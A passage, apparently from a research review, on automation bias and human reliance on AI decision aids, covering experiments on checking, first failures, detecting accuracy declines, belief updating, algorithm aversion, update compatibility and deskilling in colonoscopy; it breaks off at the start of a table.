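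The evidence that checking declines is less clear than the theory. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 56 engineering students in Berlin on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve leaked or jammed or a sensor broke, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Most of them had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and they could verify its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs. Over three 40-minute blocks in which the aid was right, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but kept opening about 93% of the necessary ones.

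That looks more like efficiency than neglect. The students did skip more steps when checking took more work, completing 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough and 91% when they also had to intervene in the system to rule out another fault. These declines are small, but a laboratory session lasts only hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits develop over months and years in real work. Counting clicks also can't show whether a student took in the reading.

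### The first failure

Wickens argues that people cope worst with an aid's first failure because they don't expect it at all. In one experiment he describes, students steered a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. For some, the system drew the recommended path as an orange line, which they followed by hand. For others, an autopilot followed the line. After several hours of practice and six trials without an error, the system received the wrong coordinates and the line ran into a table. A separate warning of nearby hazards failed on the same trial. Students using the autopilot had done better than those steering by hand while the coordinates were right, but on this trial they did worse.

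A diagnostic aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two in a process-control simulation. Two groups first worked through several faults with an aid that made no mistakes. Then, without warning, one group got a wrong diagnosis and the other got none. A control group worked without an aid throughout. Those who lost the aid took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

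A similar experiment by Clegg and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. Its 49 participants ran the same life-support simulation as the Berlin students, and an alarm alerted them to every fault.

| The aid's diagnosis | Correct repairs, as a share of all repairs tried | Time the oxygen or nitrogen level was out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 85 seconds |
| Wrong (first failure) | 17% | 177 seconds |
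| Missing (second failure) | 66% | 130 seconds |

When the diagnosis was missing, participants could see that they had no advice, and they took many more diagnostic steps before ordering a repair. A wrong diagnosis looked just like the correct ones before it. However, the order of events exaggerates the contrast, because the wrong diagnosis always came first. By the time the diagnosis went missing, all participants had already experienced one failure and had reason to be careful. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups, and they found a difference in the same direction.

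The training for this experiment included a warning that the aid could fail and that it was important to verify its diagnoses, but this evidently wasn't enough. The early-morning participants took more diagnostic steps when the advice was wrong than when it was correct, perhaps to make up for being tired, while the afternoon group did not. Yet the accuracy of the two groups' repairs did not differ significantly.

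Professionals are vulnerable too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. Few hospitals would keep an AI product that was wrong on 30% of cases, and the figures average over all 12 errors, so they don't isolate the response to the first one. Even so, both groups went along with wrong suggestions most of the time, though the very experienced radiologists did so less often.

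People reject some of what a machine recommends. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre 75% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, so they must have caught some of the errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

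That last experiment measured only commission errors, because participants always saw a recommendation before they could correct anything. Measuring omission errors requires a different design, in which the aid sometimes gives no alert when it should and the experimenter records whether anyone notices. The experiment's limitation matters for hospitals, where a drifting model may miss patients without raising an alert.

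### Three ways to follow wrong advice

In the first Berlin experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses during the test and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 ordered the wrong repair. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so a failure to check doesn't explain most of the misses. The timing of their clicks showed that students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they usually did, as if they had stopped to puzzle over numbers that didn't fit, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

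Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why. In it, 88 engineering students used the most automated version of the aid, which also carried out the repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and eleven students followed it. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to each other. By comparing the answers with the computer's log, the researchers could distinguish students who hadn't opened the readings from those who had opened them but not taken them in.

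Six of the 11 had not opened all the necessary readings. The natural remedy for people like them is to make checking quicker or to leave more time for it. Wickens describes an experiment on quicker checking with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended how to keep aircraft apart and worked perfectly for several blocks, then sent one plane into the path of another. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side, so they could see at a glance where a recommended climb would lead. The display greatly reduced the harm done by the first failure and slightly improved routine work.

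More information on the screen doesn't always help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed wrong advice 61% of the time with a more transparent aid and 51% with the ordinary version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prompts to verify advice have also achieved little, according to research reviewed in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, although people who verified more, for example by looking up a drug in a reference, followed wrong advice less often.

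Four students had opened everything and still couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Psychologists know this effect from other settings as inattentional blindness, in which people look at something without noticing it. The students might instead have read the figure correctly and misremembered it a moment later, but the unhurried clicking in the first experiment makes that less likely. And only four of the 77 students who caught the error had trouble recalling the readings.

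Telling these four to check would not have helped, because they had already checked. A hospital audit that counted how often staff opened the chart would also have missed the problem. It might work better to require a step that people cannot complete without taking in the information, such as writing down the reading or their own diagnosis before the aid's answer appears, though Manzey and colleagues did not test this.

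The last of the 11 had read the figures, knew that they contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. He couldn't give a clear reason. An easier or more careful check would not have helped him, because he already had the evidence and gave it too little weight. Someone in his position needs to know how often the aid is wrong and on what kinds of case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations among possible remedies for automation bias, along with ways to counter mental shortcuts such as fixing on the first suggestion. In an organisation, people also need permission to overrule the system. They may discount evidence against it more often there, as the Post Office prosecutions suggest, than students do in a laboratory, where they have no manager to answer to.

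Eleven errors are too few to say how common each route is elsewhere. The experiment gives better evidence on the effect of an earlier failure. Of the 44 students who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, two followed its wrong advice at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure also checked more, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92% for the others. Earlier Berlin experiments on training had found something similar, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists exposure to failures among the remedies that have so far had little success.

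If each correct answer makes people check a little less, as the attention account suggests, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses should have done worse than those who had seen five. But among students who had not seen the aid fail earlier, three of 22 went wrong after 20 correct diagnoses and six of 22 after five. The difference could easily be due to chance, and two hours may be too short for the habit to form. For now, the experiment supports the idea that people who have never seen an aid fail are at greater risk, but not that the risk grows with each success.

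### How many cases it takes to detect a decline

Even a doctor who checks everything attentively enough to catch single errors still has to decide whether they mean that the AI aid has become less reliable. An aid that is right 95% of the time is wrong once in 20 cases on average, and sometimes twice in a row, so she needs to see enough cases to be confident that its accuracy has fallen and that the errors aren't just chance.

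No one could detect a decline better than an ideal observer, an imaginary person who forgets nothing and weighs every result exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose this observer starts by considering two possibilities equally likely: the aid is still right 95% of the time, or it is now right only 80% of the time. A wrong answer is four times as likely from the worse aid (20% against 5%), so each error multiplies the odds of a decline by four. A correct answer is slightly more likely from the better aid, so it multiplies the odds by 80/95, or about 0.84. About eight correct answers therefore cancel one error.

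The observer announces a decline when the odds reach 100 to 1. Because odds multiply, it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. The observer needs a total of ln(100), about 4.6, and each case contributes a little on average. Dividing the total by the average contribution gives the expected number of cases:

cases needed ≈ ln(100) / D

D = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the old accuracy and q is the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish one set of probabilities from another. The first part of the formula covers correct answers, which are weak evidence against a decline, and the second covers errors, which are strong evidence for one. For a fall from 95% to 80%, D is 0.140, so the observer needs about 33 cases to notice the decline. Over 33 cases, an aid that is 80% accurate makes six or seven errors,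 compared with one or two for an aid that is 95% accurate.

The observer has to learn whether the aid was right in each of these cases. If the observer finds out in only one case in ten, it takes about 330 cases to get the 33.

| Fall in accuracy | D | Verified cases for odds of 10 to 1 | Verified cases for odds of 100 to 1 | All cases for 100 to 1, if one in ten is verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
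| 95% to 80% | 0.140 | 16 | 33 | 330 |
| 99% to 95% | 0.041 | 56 | 112 | 1,115 |
| 95% to 90% | 0.021 | 111 | 223 | 2,230 |

A doctor who gets ten recommendations a day and finds out whether one of them was correct would need 33 working days to detect even the largest of these declines. In that time the aid would give her about 66 wrong answers. The fall from 99% to 95% means five times as many errors, but she would need more than 100 working days to detect it.

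These figures are approximate averages. The true averages are a few cases higher because the odds overshoot 100 to 1. The number of cases needed also varies widely by chance. Four errors in a row would settle the question at once, but an unlucky observer might need twice the average number of cases.

She could act sooner by accepting weaker evidence. Odds of 10 to 1 take half as many cases to reach as odds of 100 to 1, but they produce more false alarms. If an aid hasn't changed, the chance that bad luck will ever push the odds to 10 to 1 is at most 1 in 10, compared with at most 1 in 100 for odds of 100 to 1. A hospital that tested 50 unchanged aids once each could expect up to five false alarms at the lower threshold and would probably have none at the higher one. Each false alarm may lead staff to drop a good aid or take the next warning less seriously.

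The ideal observer has an easier task than a real doctor because it knows in advance how large the decline would be and starts from even odds that the aid has changed. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 in 50 chance of a change needs about 61 verified cases instead of 33 to reach the same confidence. Such a low estimate is reasonable after a long run of success, which is one more reason why a decline at that point takes time to notice.

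People can give too little weight to an AI system's errors when those errors do no harm. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants identified something themselves, saw an automated recommendation and then gave a final answer. Wrong recommendations reduced their trust less when the final answer was right anyway. An ideal observer would give the error full weight either way. A doctor who catches an absurd dose recommended by an AI system before it reaches the patient may feel that all is well, even though the error is one of the few signs she will get that the system is failing.

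If errors move from one kind of case to another, overall accuracy may not reveal the change. In the earlier example of the scan-reading program, a radiologist who kept a perfect overall tally would have concluded that the update had improved the program. To notice the problem, she would have to keep separate tallies for different kinds of patient. If one kind makes up a tenth of her scans, she would need about 330 scans to collect 33 verified cases of it, even if she learned the outcome of every scan.

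A doctor who doesn't learn the correct answers can still compare the aid's answers with her own, which is in effect what Finlayson and colleagues advise when they suggest watching for disagreement with the model. This can reveal a decline, but it takes more cases than checking the aid against the correct answers. Suppose she answers yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. If the aid's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, their rate of agreement falls from 81.5% to 71%. By the same formula, she needs about 142 cases to detect the change, more than four times as many as when she learns the correct answers. On questions where she could only guess, she and the aid would agree half the time whatever its accuracy, so she couldn't detect a decline this way.

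The outcomes a radiologist learns about depend on what the AI aid recommended. If it flags a harmless shadow, a biopsy shows the error within days. If it misses a tumour, nobody may find out until the patient falls ill and perhaps goes to another hospital. So she is likely to notice quickly when the aid starts raising too many false alarms, but to notice slowly, or not at all, when it starts missing disease.

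Some people fail to adapt because they lack feedback. If a doctor never learns the outcomes and can't judge the cases herself, she gets no evidence about whether the aid has become less reliable, however many cases she sees. Attention and experience only help her use the evidence she does get. A hospital can supply some of what is missing by following up a random sample of cases, including those in which the aid found nothing wrong, and by pooling the results from all the doctors who use the aid.

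## Revising reliance once there is evidence

A doctor who has good evidence that her AI aid has become less accurate still has to decide what to do the next time it disagrees with her. She could keep relying on it as before, stop using it, or follow it only for some patients. The right choice depends on her own accuracy as well as the aid's, and experiments suggest that people often misjudge how the two compare.

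### What correct revision looks like

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a bone is broken. The doctor is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The AI alone is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of all cases, and the doctor alone is right in 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. When they disagree, therefore,

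chance that the AI is right = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79%

and she should normally give way. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, it alone is right in 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of cases, and she alone is right in 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Now

chance that the AI is right = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) ≈ 39%

so she should keep her own answer. If she goes on giving way, she will be right 60% of the time instead of 70%.

When they disagree, she should switch to favoring her own answer only if the AI becomes less accurate than she is. If the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, it makes two and a half times as many errors, but she should still defer to it because it would be right in 56% of their disagreements. Agreement is also weaker evidence after a decline. An answer they share is right 95% of the time when the AI's accuracy is 90%, but only 78% of the time when it is 60%.

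Her 70% is an average, and she will be surer of some answers than others. If she has good reason to be 95% sure of an answer, she should keep it even when the AI at its best gives a different one. If she is only 55% sure, she should accept even the weakened AI's answer.

The doctor and the AI may also make the same mistakes, for instance because a blurred image misleads both. Suppose the AI is again 90% accurate and both are wrong on 8% of cases, instead of the 3% that unrelated errors would produce. They now disagree in 24% of cases instead of 34%, and the AI is right in 92% of those disagreements. Shared errors never change which of them she should follow on a two-answer question, because that depends only on who is more accurate overall. But they make agreement less reassuring, since an answer both give is right 89% of the time instead of 95%, and fewer disagreements alert her to a problem.

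It matters more if the AI's errors cluster in one kind of case. Suppose it is right for 98% of adults but only 58% of children, who make up a fifth of her patients. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If she follows it for adults and relies on herself for children, 92.4% of her decisions will be right, more than either could achieve alone.

### How far people move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how people revise their beliefs about an AI from one answer to the next. They had 240 American adults work through ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. On each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then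 estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The researchers compared these estimates with a standard rule from probability theory:

new belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the person's belief at the start, c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong answers since then, and S is the number of past cases the starting belief counts as. Someone who starts at 80% with an S of 10 should drop to about 73% after one error. To estimate S, the researchers asked people beforehand what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. On average, people changed their belief in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required, which in this example would be a drop to about 76%.

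If the doctor revises her belief by only half as much as the rule prescribes, she can take much longer to correct it. Suppose she believes that her AI is right 90% of the time, with an S of 10, but it is right only 60% of the time. Under the rule, her belief would fall on average to 70%, which is her own accuracy, after 20 cases with known outcomes. With half-sized revisions, she would need about 80 cases, because each new case counts for less as the evidence accumulates.

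However, the rule assumes that the AI's accuracy never changes. A doctor whose belief rests on 200 past cases would need 400 new ones to reach the same point, even if she followed the rule perfectly. After the AI is updated or her patients change, she should give the old record less weight. A perfect score in this experiment would not show that someone adapts well when the AI's reliability changes. Experiments that change the aid partway through, such as one with chess advice, test that more directly.

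Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, because the tasks were unrelated. But people thought they were dealing with a single AI system, and it may be reasonable to expect a system that is good at one task to be somewhat better at another. That expectation is still risky with language models, because their abilities are so uneven.

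An average of half a step could mean that everyone moves a little or that some people move fully while others don't move at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* to find out which. After 67% of the answers, the reported belief did not change. When people did change it, they moved about 95% as far as the rule required. The 95% figure is not a pure learning rate, because it excludes every case in which someone decided not to change their belief.

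Personality only partly explained why some people did not revise their estimates of the AI's accuracy. Many people who never revised their estimate in one task did revise it in another, and bigger surprises made a revision more likely. Some people never revised in any of the three tasks, even though their estimates were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy at the start of a task and still 30 points away at the end. The other participants started equally far off and ended 21 points away.

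Someone who reports the same number as before may still have learned something, because people round their answers and may not bother to report a small change. But if a hospital wants staff to revise their reliance on an AI, the reanalysis suggests that a summary such as "wrong in 8 of the last 20 cases" may work better than reporting errors one by one. A summary is more surprising than a single error, although this experiment didn't test one.

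### When the AI is wrong every time

People in those experiments always learned the correct answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, examined what happens when people don't. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. The questions were tricky, and students got only about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered them again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers chose which answer it would argue for and told it to be as persuasive as possible, using false claims if necessary.

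The AI built a track record over the first four conversations, always arguing for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while another 128 students in Experiment 2 did not. Both experiments ended with a question the participant had felt very unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It ended with a question each student had answered correctly with great confidence, so the AI's last advice was always wrong. The table shows how many people switched to the AI's answer in the final conversation.

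| Confidence in own answer | Feedback on earlier questions | Switched, if the AI had always been right | Switched, if the AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| High (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied much less on an AI that had been wrong. Without feedback, the AI's record had no reliable effect on how much they relied on it, whether or not they were confident.

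The 61% is less damning than it looks, because the AI's final advice in Experiment 1 was correct for about half of the participants, and people as unsure as these would switch about 40% of the time by chance. Deferring to the AI may also have been reasonable. Someone who starts out believing that the AI is right 90% of the time, with an S of 10, should still estimate its accuracy at 64% after four errors in a row. If their own answer is barely better than a guess, the disagreement calculation favours the AI's answer.

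It is harder to justify the 21% who gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of, on the advice of an AI they knew had just been wrong four times. But the group was small, and the result was not clearly above the roughly 3% expected by chance. These students had also just learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, because the researchers had picked the questions that way. The feedback gave them reason to doubt themselves as well as the AI. This self-doubt was reasonable, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong.

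People without feedback did notice some of the AI's errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded 83% of the time in the group whose AI was always right and 53% in the group whose AI was always wrong. Yet by the final question, both groups were persuaded equally often. People in the second group had rejected particular answers without concluding that the AI was unreliable. Similarly, a nurse could override several bad alerts in a week, each for a good reason, without considering them together as evidence about the alert system.

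Even people who conclude that an AI is unreliable may still follow it. In Experiment 1, participants who had received feedback rated the always-wrong AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them followed it anyway.

Experiment 4 compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisors and gave all participants feedback. In the first conversation, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human advisor. By the end, they switched 90% of the time if the AI had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. People's trust in the AI was high before they had evidence of its accuracy, so experience mostly lowered it.

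These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary decision aids, because participants earned nothing for correct answers and few hospital systems try to persuade doctors. In Experiment 3, some students had no conversation and saw only a line claiming that a particular answer was correct, which is closer to an alert on a screen. After four wrong hints, 6% of those with feedback and 16% of those without it followed the last one. A doctor who discusses a diagnosis with a chatbot is more like the students who had conversations, although the chatbot would not normally be trying to mislead her.

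### Giving up a useful aid

People can also revise too far and abandon an aid that is still more accurate than they are. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this tendency its name. The task in its five studies was to predict how well business students had done or how many airline passengers various American states had. Depending on the group, participants saw how accurate a statistical model was, how accurate a person was, both, or neither. Then they decided whether their bonus should depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Most participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts before choosing, although the usual summary is that people drop a machine after one mistake.

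The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and almost twice as large in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had also seen the human forecasts, 83% of whom had seen the model do better.

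Participants who had expected the model to do better had reason to lose confidence in it. Its forecasts for the business students missed by about 23 percentile points on average, and in the first study they would have earned participants less than $2 of a possible $10. But people's own forecasts missed by about 27 points and would have earned even less. Seeing the model's errors consistently lowered confidence in the model, while seeing a person's errors mostly left confidence in that person unchanged. Among those who were equally confident in both, most bet on the person. The doctor would make the mistake of switching to a less accurate option if her AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 75% and she went back to her own judgement, which is right 70% of the time.

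Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, which complicates the idea that people dislike algorithms. Their finding is compatible with the 2015 studies, where participants who had not yet seen the model's forecasts also had more confidence in them than in a person's. As with the chatbots, trust started high and fell when participants saw the model make errors.

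Reliance doesn't always collapse after people see an AI make errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had kept making errors at the same rate, the chance to use it would have been worth at most 45, 35 and 25 cents, because success also depended on how well participants wrote their instructions. Bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by up to 20, so people seem to have reacted too weakly to additional errors, much as Biswas and colleagues found. But nobody saw a flawless tool, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a first error reduces reliance.

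People may be more likely to keep using a good aid if they have some control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. For example, a hospital might let doctors adjust a risk score, but only within a narrow range, because a doctor who is less accurate than the score will often make it worse.

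### When an update moves the errors

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how people cope when an update changes which cases an AI gets wrong. They used an online game in which workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI recommended answers and was right 80% of the time. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead use a checking process that was always right, but its cost left them with no gain or loss.

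Workers earned nothing on average if they accepted every recommendation or if they checked every object. To make money, they had to learn where the AI went wrong, for example on blue squares, and check only those objects. A worker who knew exactly where the AI went wrong would earn 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the updated AI erred only on some of the cases it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, the update introduced new errors, and they did worse than workers whose AI had not been updated at all. Their scores later stabilised as they learned the new pattern, which they could do because the game showed them the result of every decision. Each mistake cost them 16 cents. A doctor may wait months to learn that she was wrong, and the patient bears the consequences.

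Bansal and colleagues propose a score for how well an update preserves what users know:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

They retrained models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. The new models were more accurate, but compatibility was between 40% and 76%. Developers can raise compatibility by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old model got right. A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only a little, while very high compatibility reduced it more. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) tailored the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by much more for some users.

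An update can score high and still cause a serious problem. In the earlier example, the new version of the scan-reading program got 920 of the old version's 950 correct scans right, so the update would score 97%. But the radiologist missed all 30 of the new version's errors.

People find it hard to judge from examples whether an update has helped, unless someone chooses the examples well. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simple software agent that collected coloured balls on a board and tried to avoid lava. After each round of corrections, the system proposed a new version, and most participants watched it beside the old one and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

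Some people watched both versions of the agent on the board where they had just made their corrections. When an update was harmful across boards, only 42% of their choices were correct. Other people saw a board where the two versions' scores differed most, and 73% of their choices were correct. Solomon and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a habit of assuming that feedback helps. The familiar board may also have misled people, because some updates did improve the agent there but made it worse elsewhere.

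Participants thought the familiar board better showed how their corrections had changed the agent, so asking users which demonstration they preferred would have led to the wrong choice. A hospital could apply this finding by running both versions of a program on the same old scans and showing radiologists those where the answers differ. We don't know whether this works as well for experts with real scans.

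### Trusting less and trusting selectively

Someone who learns that an AI has changed can trust it less in general, or work out where it now fails and distrust it only there. The difference can matter a lot, as it does for the doctor whose AI struggles with children. Suppose an update raises the AI's overall accuracy from 90% to 92%, and it is now right for 98% of children but only 90.5% of adults. The doctor is still right for 70% of each group.

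| What the doctor does | Correct decisions before the update | Correct decisions after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI for every patient | 90% | 92% |
| Follows it for adults, decides alone for children | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Decides alone for every patient | 70% | 70% |

Her selective rule was the best choice before the update, but if she keeps it she will now do worse than someone who simply follows the AI. She would probably notice a change, since the AI now makes almost five times as many errors with adults. But if she responds by trusting it less in general and going back to her own judgement, she will do worse still. The correct response is to start relying on it for children, which its new errors with adults would not suggest to her. To discover this, she would have to keep comparing its answers for children with the outcomes, even though she had stopped using those answers.

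Researchers can distinguish general distrust from selective distrust by measuring how often people accept the AI's correct answers and how often they replace its wrong answers with correct ones. General distrust should make people accept fewer correct answers but help them fix more wrong ones, while better selectivity can improve both measures. Cohen, Feng and colleagues used these measures in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), with an AI that was right on six questions out of ten.

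On logic questions from an American law-school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. People who also saw an explanation written by a language model accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. They answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, more than the AI did alone. They relied on the AI more selectively, but still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

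The same kind of explanation did not help with visual puzzles. People who saw one accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the AI's estimated probability for each option accepted fewer correct answers (75.8%) and corrected more wrong ones (37.5%), which looks more like general caution. With only 20 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

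An explanation of a logical argument gives the reader steps to check, which may be why it helped there. The low rate of correction on the puzzles also reflects how hard they were. People who worked without the AI solved only about a quarter of them, so many who suspected an answer was wrong would have had no better one to replace it with.

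## Keeping the ability to decide without the AI

Rejecting wrong advice helps a patient only if the doctor can make a better judgement herself. The doctor in the earlier example was right 70% of the time, so she did well to keep her own answers once the AI's accuracy fell to 60%. Suppose that years of following the AI have lowered her own accuracy to 55%. Even if she notices the AI's decline and estimates its size correctly, she will still get more cases right by following it.

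A doctor's skill also helps her notice the AI's decline when she can only compare its answers with her own. In the earlier example, a doctor who was right 85% of the time needed about 142 cases to detect the decline. If her accuracy slips to 70%, she needs about 570, because far more of the disagreements are her mistakes. Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through reliance on an aid, can therefore make people slower to see that an AI has failed and worse at working without it.

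### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider the operator unreliable, and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic controls and takes over when something goes wrong.

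Running a plant by hand used to give operators daily practice. An experienced operator could move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner made it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the automatic controls may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They may then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

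Bainbridge expected knowledge to fade too, because people recall best what they use often. She also thought operators learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

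Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of operators. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, which were "riding on their skills". Their successors would never have a chance to acquire those skills. The last irony she describes is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give people the least practice.

The paper is an argument with examples, and much of it concerns the physical control of a process. It doesn't establish whether, or how quickly, a doctor who examines images would lose her skill.

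### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI program in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The program was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures and had about 28 years' experience on average.

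In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

All the centres introduced the AI within three weeks of each other, and there was no comparison group that never used it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

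Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in the detection rate after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

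The results with the AI switched on raise another doubt. With it, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found on their own a few months earlier. AI had raised detection by about 8 points on average in randomised trials, so it should have made up for most or all of a 6-point loss of skill. The low rate with AI suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. The Polish team called its work "hypothesis-generating" in its reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, and to others who had written to the journal about the study.

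Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had practised for decades and still did almost half of their colonoscopies unaided, so it would be surprising if they forgot their skills in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. Attention might recover much faster than a lost skill would.

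In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

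| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
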